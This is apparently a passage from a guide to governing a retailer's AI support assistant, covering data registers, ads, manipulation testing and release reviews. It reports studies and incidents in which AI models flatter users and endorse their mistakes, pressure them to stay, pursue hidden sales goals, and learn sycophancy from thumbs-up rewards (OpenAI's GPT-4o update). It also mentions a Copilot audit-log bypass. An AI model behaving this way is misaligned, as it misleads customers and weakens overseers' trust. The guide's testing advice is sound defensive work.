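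### A register of permitted uses

The retailer can put its decisions into a register with one row for each type of data or inference. Four rows might look like this:

| Data or inference | Permitted uses | Forbidden uses | Retention | User control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe size the customer gave | Filter products; warn if a brand runs small | False scarcity; guesses about age or health | Two years after the last shoe order; six months for a child's size | See, correct or delete it |
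| Order history | Handle returns and guarantees; send reminders the customer asked for | Guess income, pregnancy or illness; set prices | As long as guarantee and tax law require; two years for recommendations | Download it; switch off its use in recommendations |
| Health detail the customer volunteers, such as arthritis | Answer the current request, for example by finding a light kettle | Advertising, prices, refunds, sharing with suppliers | End of the conversation, unless she explicitly agrees to save it | Decide before the assistant saves it; delete it at any time |
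| Inferred money worries or readiness to accept a low offer | None | All uses, including storage | None; delete on discovery | See any note that slipped through; report it and ask for a review of past offers |

The retention periods differ because some information goes out of date faster. A child's shoe size may be wrong within months, while an adult's usually stays the same for years. The health detail will also remain in the conversation record, which the retailer may need for complaints, so the software has to stop the assistant from retrieving it there.

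The last row still allows the assistant to help with money problems. If a customer asks for the cheapest kettle because she has lost her job, the assistant should show it to her. It may act on her request, but it may not save a judgement about her finances or use one to decide what to offer her.

Engineers can turn the register into a guardrail by labelling each note with its row and letting each function read only notes from rows that list that function. For example, the product search can read the shoe size, while the function that calculates refunds can read the order and the returns policy, but no notes. The software does not save a note that fits no row. A team that wants to use a new inference, such as "is probably moving house", has to propose a row for it, and a named owner outside the sales team has to approve that row.

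The labels cannot control what a model infers during a conversation. If the assistant has access to two years of purchases, it might infer money worries from a switch to cheaper brands and act on them without saving anything. The retailer should therefore give each function only the data it needs. Recommending a kettle filter requires data on which kettle the customer owns, but not on what she paid for her last ten orders.

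The team should also check what the memory store contains. Suppose it has 400,000 notes, and a reviewer finds that 12 of 300 randomly chosen notes break the register's rules. The estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 6%, so between 7,000 and 25,000 notes in the store probably break the rules. The team needs to find out how these notes got past the filter, correct the filter and run it again over the whole store.

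Customers should be able to switch memory off without losing anything that doesn't depend on it. If a retailer makes customers with memory off wait longer for refunds, it penalises them for choosing privacy and can't treat other customers' decision to leave memory on as a free choice.

### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI may show ads to ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 31 August 2026). It selects ads based on the topic of the current conversation and the user's general location and device type. For example, someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may see a mattress ad next to the answer.

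OpenAI doesn't use memories or earlier conversations to choose ads unless the user agrees to personalised ads. If she agrees, it can also use her activity in ChatGPT, including the ads she has interacted with and context from her conversations. She can change this choice later in the settings. Refusing personalisation doesn't remove the ads, so a user who wants none needs a plan without them.

OpenAI says that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it labels ads and places them apart from the answers. It also says that advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but no conversations, memories or personal details. Users cannot confirm these claims by looking at the screen, so outside measurement is important. A team that copies the arrangement should also check the current terms, since OpenAI was still updating its privacy policy in August.

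Keeping ads out of the answer protects the quality of the advice, and keeping conversations from advertisers protects privacy. Neither measure stops an ad from reaching someone at a bad moment. If the retailer selected ads only by the current topic, a customer who mentioned a funeral could still see one for an expensive memorial product. This would require no memory, and it is unclear whether selecting an ad based on a single message would count as profiling under Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

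The retailer might earn money by letting kettle manufacturers pay for a place in the assistant's recommendations. Suppose it earns 4 euros on an ordinary kettle and 6 on a sponsored one. An assistant trained to maximise revenue would learn to recommend the sponsored kettle even to customers whom the other one suits better. EU consumer law already prohibits showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher position, and the answer to "which kettle should I buy?" may well count as a search result. The retailer could adopt these rules:

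- The assistant chooses its recommendations before the advertising software runs, and nobody trains or rewards it on advertising income.
- The advertising software receives a product category, such as "kettles", but never the conversation or the memory notes.
- Each ad appears in its own box, outside the assistant's answer, with the word "Advertisement" and the name of the company that paid.
- No ads appear in conversations about complaints, refunds, health, bereavement or money problems.
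- Customers can switch off personalised ads in one step, and the assistant doesn't ask them to reconsider.

The fourth rule needs software that recognises these subjects. The software will miss some, and when it is unsure, it should leave the ad out. If a fifth of the 10,000 daily conversations qualified for an ad and each ad earned 2 cents, the retailer would make 40 euros a day. Even if leaving out doubtful ads halved that, the 20 euros lost would be less than the price of one wrongly refused coffee machine.

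## Testing whether a product manipulates its users

The retailer can follow every rule in its register of permitted uses and still release an assistant that manipulates people. A model can flatter a customer into buying a more expensive product without using any stored note, and an instruction as ordinary as "help us sell more repair plans" may be enough to make it press people who have already said no. The retailer therefore has to test each new version for manipulation, and the figures that product teams usually collect are poor measures of it.

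### Why happy customers prove little

People tend to like an assistant that agrees with them, even when they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version *Science* published the following March, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people and also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so the effect on real relationships may be smaller. But a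 company that compared the models only on satisfaction, trust and return visits would have chosen the one that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

Time spent can mislead in the same way. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, asked 1,161 people to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after various manipulative replies, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

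Manipulated customers do not necessarily leave. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people the same replies. A companion that pretended to grab the user by the arm raised people's intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. The "one more thing" reply did not raise it, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

People often cannot report manipulation because they did not notice it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people one of three chatbots: one without ads, one that worked products into its answers without saying so, and one that labelled these ads "Sponsored". Most people who received ads noticed the products, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. With the stronger of the two models tested, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers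 without ads. About half of the people shown the label did not notice it. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) add that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions.

Each group had only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings are uncertain, and the models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are now old. But the experiment supports the retailer's rule of keeping ads out of the assistant's answers, and suggests that many customers would not notice if the retailer broke it.

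### A test plan

The retailer needs to compare what the assistant does with what a well-informed customer would want. It could test each important new version like this:

1. Run scripted conversations in which the team already knows the right answer, and count how often the assistant manipulates the customer or agrees with a mistake.
2. Repeat the scripts with memory and other personalisation switched on and off.
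3. Compare the results for different kinds of customer.
4. Give the new version to a random share of real customers, with limits that stop the experiment if they come to harm.
5. Some weeks later, ask customers whether they stand by what they chose.

Scripted customers cannot lose money, so the retailer should find as many faults as it can with them before it involves real ones.

### Writing the scripts

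De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps with scripted conversations. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two people sorted the apps' final replies into six kinds of manipulation. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so companion apps evidently don't need the tactic. The retailer can run almost the same test by having the scripted customer write "no thanks, that's all" and counting the replies that contain another offer.

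Teams can adapt other scripts from published benchmarks. *DarkBench* (2025) includes tests for favouring the developer's own products, for false friendliness that keeps people talking, and for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. For example, if a customer asks the assistant to write up her complaint, the write-up should keep her demand for a full refund. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that have a memory, including whether they confirm memories that do not exist. A scripted customer might write, "As I told you last month, I need the premium plan", when she had never said so.

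Each script also needs a counterpart in which the customer is right. Otherwise, an assistant could get a perfect score by contradicting everyone. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) used pairs of manipulative and neutral scenarios to study whether people recognise manipulation. Similar pairs would show whether the retailer's graders can tell the two kinds apart.

The team should count manipulation attempts separately from their effects, as Google DeepMind researchers did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side or option. For roughly half of these participants, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques,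 and for the rest they told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

In the policy conversations, when the researchers asked the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained one. When they gave it only the hidden goal, 8.8% did. The second figure should concern a retailer, because a sales target in the assistant's instructions is also a goal that customers cannot see.

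However, more manipulation did not reliably change more minds. The two groups that talked to the model often showed similar changes in belief and behaviour, and people who received appeals to fear or guilt tended to change less. These changes include the effect of honest arguments, so the study does not isolate the effect of manipulation. The retailer can therefore count manipulative phrases to measure how its assistant treats people, but it needs other evidence to find out what customers lose.

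### Switching personalisation on and off

Memory can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing. They counted agreement as a fault only where the model should have corrected or questioned the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of faulty agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

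The researchers also tried a different person's profile, which barely changed agreement, and a long conversation about science and mathematics, which slightly reduced it. This suggests that the personal content, not the extra text, caused the increase. The users were invented, so the 7 points do not show how often this happens in real products. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement in several models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was poor at building the profiles.

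The retailer should therefore measure its own assistant. It can repeat the kettle conversation's comparison, with and without memory, for every script, and add a third run with another customer's notes. If the assistant endorses mistakes in 8% of conversations without memory, 14% with the customer's own notes and 8% with another customer's, the customer's own notes are very probably causing the increase. The team can then remove one type of note at a time to find out which type causes it.

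A comparison group without personalisation is just as important in tests with real people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI model about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a survey, and the third group's had neither. All three groups came to feel closer to the model and to find it more competent and useful, by similar amounts. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have credited memory with the whole improvement.

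They also counted how often people revealed something personal in their messages. This increased faster in the group with memory, although people in that group did not report sharing more. The analysis was exploratory, so the difference may not hold up, but it is a good reason to examine what customers do as well as what they say in surveys.

### Checking customer groups separately

An average across all scripts doesn't show whether a change affects only some customers. If a new version endorses 30 more mistakes in 1,000 scripts than the old one, the average rises by 3 percentage points. But if all 30 occur in the 200 scripts where the customer sounds anxious, the rate rises by 15 points for those customers and stays the same for everyone else.

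The tone of a user's message can greatly affect how often a model agrees inappropriately. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without personalisation, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. A model may therefore be less likely to tell a customer that she doesn't need the premium plan if she insists that she does.

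Test results also depend on the country and the topic. In the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, results for India differed from those for the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. If the retailer tests how its assistant sells kettles in German, it will learn little about how the assistant sells repair plans in Spanish.

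The retailer's own rules forbid it to store notes about money worries, so it cannot group real customers by them. It can instead script conversations with invented customers who have those worries. Each group needs many scripts, because a rate of 8% measured on 100 conversations has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%.

### Covert and open persuasion over eight weeks

Scripts show how an assistant behaves when a subject comes up, but not how often it comes up in real use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much this can matter. They built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.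 The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was small but statistically significant on a more sensitive scale that combined three questions.

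The covert conversations had a smaller effect partly because four in ten people in that group never had one in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Those who did usually got a couple of sentences in passing. Adjusting for the people the arguments never reached doubled the estimated effect, but it was still far smaller than that of the open conversation.

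This is fairly reassuring about secret political campaigns through chatbots, at least on one little-discussed issue and with a deliberately restrained instruction. It is much less reassuring about a shop's assistant, because the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, whereas every customer who reports a broken kettle is already discussing money with the assistant and may accept a bad offer within a minute.

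Velez and colleagues found no clear change in how much people used the covert chatbot. But people rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, both by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The retailer could ask customers whether the assistant was trying to persuade them, but it would need a large sample and a comparison group to detect a difference that small.

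### A release that satisfaction would have passed

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen in a product experiment, however much the target measure improves. Suppose the retailer sells a basic repair plan for 4 euros a month and a premium one for 9. Some customers wrongly believe that they need the premium plan for an appliance they use every day. A new version of the assistant raises satisfaction, the target measure, from 71% to 73%. The guardrail metric is how often the assistant endorses this belief in scripted conversations. That number rises from 80 of 1,000 conversations with the old version to 110 of 1,000 with the new one.

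The rate has risen from 8% to 11%, with this 95% interval for the difference:

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 1,000) = 0.03 ± 0.026

The true rise is therefore plausibly between about 0.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The formula treats the two sets of conversations as independent. If both versions were tested on the same scripts, a paired analysis would usually give a narrower range.

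Before the test, the retailer decided not to release any version whose rate rose by more than 2 points. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a rise that large only about once in 20 tests. The measured rise is 3 points, so the retailer blocks the release.

Without a limit fixed in advance, the team might well have released it. Someone would have pointed out, correctly, that the true rise could be as small as 0.4 points, that the assistant still avoids the mistake in 89% of conversations, and that customers reported higher satisfaction. But customers may be more satisfied *because* the assistant agrees with them more, in which case the team would be counting the fault as a benefit. There may also be no real gain in satisfaction, since with 2,000 survey answers per version, the interval for the gain runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points.

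Sales figures would also have favoured the release, because overpayments by misled customers would have looked like success. If 200 real customers a day held the mistaken belief and the same 3-point rise applied to them, six more a day would hear that they were right. If they all bought the premium plan, about 2,190 people a year would each pay 60 euros a year more than they needed to, or about 131,000 euros in total.

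A version that is truly 3 points worse would still pass the limit about 22% of the time with 1,000 scripts per version, and about 9% of the time with 3,000. The team must not simply repeat the test until the version passes, because with 1,000 scripts it would pass at least one of three attempts about half the time. Instead, the team should read the 110 conversations, find the cause, perhaps a new instruction to be supportive, and test the corrected version on new scripts. This is still much easier than withdrawing a version that people already use, as OpenAI did with an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025.

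Once a version passes, the retailer can try it on a random share of customers, keeping each person on the same version throughout. It might use these guardrail metrics:

| Guardrail metric | What it should catch | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a right to a full refund who accept less | Offers like the voucher for the cracked kettle | Any statistically significant rise |
| Repair plans cancelled or downgraded within 30 days | Sales that customers regret | A rise of 2 percentage points |
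| New offers after a customer has said no or goodbye | Pressure to stay or buy | None in 300 randomly chosen conversations |

If 2% of customers entitled to a full refund now accept less, the retailer needs about 3,800 such cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. With 500 cases a day split equally between the versions, the test takes just over two weeks. The retailer should then pay the difference to every customer who accepted less than they were owed, whichever version they had.

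A few measures of serious harm work better than a long list of guardrail metrics, because each extra metric adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would block about 40% of harmless releases, and the team would soon look for excuses to ignore the metrics.

### Asking customers later

The customer with the kettle might say in a survey that she is pleased with her voucher, because she still doesn't know that she could have had a full refund. A useful follow-up question has to include that fact: "You were entitled to 40 euros, and we gave you a voucher for 20. Would you choose it again?" If she says no, the retailer should pay her the rest.

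For repair plans, the retailer could ask after the second monthly bill, once customers have had time to notice the cost. It should explain what the basic plan covers and ask whether they would still buy the premium one. Suppose 400 customers from each version answer, and 86% say they would under the old version but 79% under the new one. That 7-point difference has a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points. The retailer should then find out what information the new version gave people.

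People like to defend their past decisions, so the percentages will probably be too high for both versions. The comparison between versions is more reliable if similar shares of customers reply for each. A follow-up can also come too early. In a five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about regret and found no clear difference between the groups with and without personalisation, but participants had had little time to act on the advice and see how it turned out.

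### AI graders that share the fault

The retailer will usually have another AI model grade the scripted conversations, because nobody there will want to read thousands of them. That model may also reward agreement as if it were good service. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

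The researchers then used such rules to train a small model. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause the problem, so the result shows that the problem can happen but not that it is common.

A grader does better when it has the facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their grader notes on whether each user's claim was valid, and it agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The retailer can tell its grader that the basic plan covers daily use, so the grader only has to decide whether the assistant corrected the customer. A grader from a different company may also help, though models from different companies can have the same weakness.

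People still need to check the replies that the grader passed. In the repair plan test, it passed 920 of the old version's replies and 890 of the new one's. Suppose employees read 100 of each and find that the grader missed 2 endorsements in the old version and 6 in the new. That suggests it missed about 18 among the 920 and 53 among the 890. Adding these brings the totals to roughly 98 and 163, a rise of 6.5 points instead of 3. Samples of 100 are too small for a precise correction, but a gap like this is a reason to read more replies before trusting the grader again.

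### Persuasion and encouragement that people want

The size of an assistant's effect on a user cannot show whether the effect was manipulative. If a customer asks the assistant to talk her out of buying a third pair of boots and it succeeds, it has changed her mind at her own request. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the openly persuasive conversation had by far the larger effect, and participants could readily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

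The test should check whether the assistant influences the customer by giving her reasons or by bypassing her judgement. In the boots conversation, the assistant may point out that she bought two pairs this year, but it may not invent a bad review or try to shame her. It should also stop when she asks. Her request covers only the boots, so the assistant fails if it goes on to recommend slippers.

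Encouragement towards a goal is harder to judge because it works partly through repetition. If a customer sets herself a budget of 50 euros a month, a reminder at 45 euros is helpful. Testers can write a script in which she changes her mind halfway through the month, then check that the reminders stop without any reproach. The retailer can also test whether the assistant supports goals that cost the shop money as much as goals that earn it money. In half of the scripts, customers want to spend less, and in the other half they want to collect more loyalty points. If the assistant encourages the points collectors but barely mentions the budgets, it is putting the shop's goals ahead of its customers' goals.

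Some cases will remain debatable. A customer who asks for "brutal" reminders about her spending has agreed to language that would otherwise count as shaming. The retailer could allow such language for adults who explicitly choose it, but the grader would need a record of that choice.

### Effects too slow for a two-week experiment

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people who talked to a sycophantic AI over three weeks. By the end, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts. A test that ended after the first conversation would have missed these effects. Given a choice of response styles, a majority still preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

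Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants weekly and found no clear sign that the effects of covert persuasion grew over time. The retailer cannot know in advance whether its own product's effects will grow.

The retailer could therefore keep a random 2% of its customers, or 6,000 out of 300,000, on a version without memory or personal recommendations for six months. Each month, the team would compare their spending, cancelled plans, refunds and requests to speak to an employee with everyone else's. These customers would miss some useful features, so the retailer should tell them and let anyone switch. The analysis should still count those who switch as part of their original group. All of these customers should still receive security fixes and corrections of serious faults.

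The team should also count the customers who stop shopping altogether. If the assistant drives away the people it treats worst, the average for those who remain will improve.

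## Release reviews, conversation sampling and incident reviews

Test results protect customers only if someone with the power to stop a release reads them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, although some of its testers had sensed something was wrong. The company later explained in unusual detail how this happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Engineers first trained the model on examples of good answers. Then they had it answer many prompts, scored the answers with several reward signals, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals included correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer, and their relative weights shaped what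 the model learned.

OpenAI's April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although both signals still give each answer the same score.

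Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an experiment and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

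The user experiment was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version had been trained to earn good ones. Flattery that raised the model's score in training could also raise its ratings in the experiment.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was relying on the automated tests and user experiments over the testers' impressions. This mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since testers will also find many harmless changes slightly odd. But OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what the testers had noticed, instead of ignoring their doubt or cancelling the update.

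OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

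OpenAI's first, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer one, published on 2 May, the company promised to:

- block launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user experiments look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- let volunteers try some updates early;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

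The public evidence on whether OpenAI kept these promises is incomplete. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol sometimes failed to mention obstacles, which fits the promise to explain limitations, but it still released both models. That may have been reasonable, but it doesn't show that a behaviour problem can now block a launch. A launch that OpenAI delayed for this reason would be much better evidence.

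### Five routines for the support assistant

The invented retailer needs a release review, but also routines for finding what the review missed. It could use these five:

| Routine | Trigger | Participants | Evidence | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release review | New model, permission, use of data or sales instruction | Product manager, engineer, head of support, tester, person who can refuse | Test results, testers' doubts, updated documents | Release, limit or refuse | Signed form |
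| Conversation reading | Every Tuesday | One person each from product, engineering and support | 60 conversations with memory notes | What to investigate | Problems, each with an owner |
| Override and complaint review | Second Monday of the month | Head of support, reviewer, engineer | Overrides, complaints, requests for an employee | Which causes to fix | Fixes and deadlines |
| Incident review | Serious error, or an error count above its threshold | People who handled it, feature owner, someone from another team | Logs, timeline, list of affected customers | Compensation, fixes, tighter checks | Incident report |
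| Safeguard check | First week of each quarter | Head of support, engineer | Latest proof that each safeguard works | Repair, replace or retire | Dated register |

If three people each read 20 conversations a week at three minutes each, the reading takes three hours a week, or 13 a month. Two release reviews a month, with five people for an hour each, take another 10. The monthly review might take 4.5 hours and the safeguard check an average of 2. The total is about 30 hours a month, not counting incidents or the time needed to run the tests. The retailer should put those hours in people's schedules, because a routine that depends on spare time will probably stop in the first busy month.

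### A release form and the person who can refuse

The higher refund limit planned for January would need a release review. Suppose the product manager has also added an instruction to settle complaints quickly. The completed form might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Version 3.4: refund limit rises from 200 to 300 euros; new instruction to "settle complaints quickly" |
| Planned release | 11 January 2027, all customers |
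| Worst plausible harm | Customers accept less than we owe them; a fraudster claims several refunds of 299 euros |
| Limits in the software | 300 euros per refund and 600 per customer per day; full entitlement shown before any voucher |
| Refund tests | No wrong payments in 600 test cases, so the true rate is probably below 0.5% |
| Manipulation tests | Endorsed a customer's mistake in 82 of 1,000 conversations (version 3.3: 80). Within the limit |
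| Trial with 5% of customers | Satisfaction 74% (version 3.3: 72%) |
| Testers' doubts | Two of five testers felt the assistant was "in a hurry". It closed 3 of 40 complaints before the customer had agreed |
| Stopping it | On-call engineer can restore version 3.3. Practice on 8 December took 4 minutes, with about 140 more actions in that time |
| Documents | Help page, business instructions and change notice ready |
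| Decision | **Not yet.** Remove the new instruction, repeat the tests and add 200 complaint conversations. Resubmit by 4 January |
| Decided by | Ines Moreau, head of customer protection, 14 December 2026. Deputy: Tomas Berg |

Every measured result on this form is acceptable, but Moreau still refuses because of what the testers noticed. The testers should write their entry before they see the scores, since they could dismiss their doubts after seeing good ones. Moreau's answer also allows the product team to release the higher refund limit on time if the complaint conversations show no problem without the new instruction.

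Moreau needs enough independence to refuse a release, so she works outside sales, her bonus does not depend on release dates, and only the chief executive can overrule her, in writing. The release software should also require approval from her or her deputy, so that nothing is released while a form is unanswered. If she approves every form for a year, the chief executive should ask why, but should not set a target for refusals or overrides.

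For a spelling correction, the product team can replace this form with a few factual questions, such as whether the change affects money, memory or permissions. A "yes" to any of them leads to the full review.

### Reading customers' conversations

The weekly reading is meant to find problems that nobody has thought to measure. Readers should therefore write down what would have bothered them as the customer before they go through a list of known faults. Forty of the 60 conversations should be chosen at random. The other 20 can come from risky situations, such as complaints that ended with a voucher, as long as the team reports the two groups separately.

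If a team reads 40 random conversations a week, a fault that affects 2% of conversations has a 55% chance of appearing in one week's sample and a 96% chance of appearing within four weeks. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 will probably be missed for months. Even when a fault appears in the sample, the readers still have to recognise it.

These conversations may mention addresses, illnesses and family quarrels. Under the GDPR, the retailer needs a legal basis for reading them, must tell customers that it does so and may use only the data it needs. Health details and other specially protected data need a further justification. The retailer should settle these points with its data protection officer or a lawyer before staff read any conversations. Its privacy notice could say, "Our staff read a small sample of conversations to find and correct mistakes."

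Before anyone reads a conversation, software should replace names, addresses and order numbers with a code. The text is still personal data, because a customer who describes her daughter's wedding in a small town may be easy to recognise. The retailer also has to be able to find her again if it owes her money, so someone outside the reading group should keep the key to the codes. It could add these rules:

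- Readers use a tool that logs every conversation they open and does not let them export text.
- A reader who recognises a customer passes the conversation to someone else.
- The software deletes the copies after 90 days, while the list of problems remains.
- Nobody uses the conversations for marketing.

Excluding every conversation about illness or debt from the sample would protect privacy, but it would also hide how the assistant treats customers who are easy to exploit. If the law allows the retailer to read these conversations, two specially trained readers could review them.

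Statistical analysis exposes fewer private details to staff. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study of 37.5 million Copilot conversations, which researchers analysed in aggregate after removing identifying details. Such analysis can show what people use an assistant for and at what times of day. It is less useful for judging whether one customer got a fair offer, so the retailer could use software to find unusual patterns and have people read a few examples of each.

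### Learning from complaints and incidents

The monthly review is most useful when the team compares complaints with what its reviewers did. Suppose the retailer upholds 90 complaints about refused refunds in November, and a reviewer had approved the refusal in 30 of them. Those 30 are real errors that the reviewers missed, so the team can copy them for its next test with seeded errors. Overrides may also share a cause. If 40 of the month's 70 overrides concern the return period, the engineers should investigate that first.

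Some problems can't wait for the monthly meeting. If personal data leaks, for example, the GDPR may give the retailer only 72 hours to notify the authority. Suppose a customer downloads her data, finds the note about her money worries and complains about the voucher for her cracked kettle. The retailer could respond as follows:

1. The on-call employee switches off voucher offers and saves the logs, the memory notes and the software version before anything overwrites them.
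2. An engineer searches for other customers who accepted less than they were owed after the assistant had read a similar note, and finds 260.
3. The retailer pays each of them the difference, 18 euros on average and 4,680 euros in total, and explains why.
4. The review group reconstructs the events and asks at each point what could have stopped them. "The AI made a mistake" is not a useful answer. The memory filter let the note through, the refund function could read it, and the review screen hid it.
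5. Each of these three faults gets an owner and a deadline. A month later, someone who did not work on the fixes tries to reproduce the problem.

The group should not use the review to punish the reviewer who closed the case, because employees who expect punishment will report fewer mistakes.

Rehearsal makes the first steps faster. Microsoft has written incident playbooks on 13 topics and practises them with simulated incidents. Microsoft also reports that outside researchers found attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log meant to record such access. Because another logging system had captured the activity, Microsoft could examine more than 90 million records, and it found no evidence of harm to customers. The retailer should likewise keep the payment system's log separate from the assistant's, so that it has a second record to check.

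### Finding safeguards that have lapsed

A safeguard can stop working without causing an incident that anyone notices. An engineer may switch off the memory filter during a busy sale and forget to switch it back on, or the person who ran the weekly reading may leave. The quarterly check therefore requires recent proof, such as a failed attempt to store a forbidden note, a test call in which the AI notice plays, and the last three records of each routine.

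Suppose the register lists 40 safeguards, of which 31 work, 4 fail and 5 haven't been tested since the last check. The retailer should act on all nine that aren't known to work. It can also prevent some lapses by making every temporary exception expire after seven days unless someone renews it.

During the check, reviewers should also remove safeguards that have become useless and record why. Otherwise the list will grow until staff stop taking it seriously. The people who run a safeguard may judge it too generously, so someone independent should also check it from time to time.

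### Central review at Microsoft

Large companies have too many releases for one group to examine each in depth. Microsoft sends a project to what it calls a Sensitive Use review if foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI received more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. More than 30% involved agents or similar systems. Experts also advised on nearly 2,500 generative AI cases before release. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that match the risk. Microsoft has added quality checks because a wrong answer could lead to too light a review.

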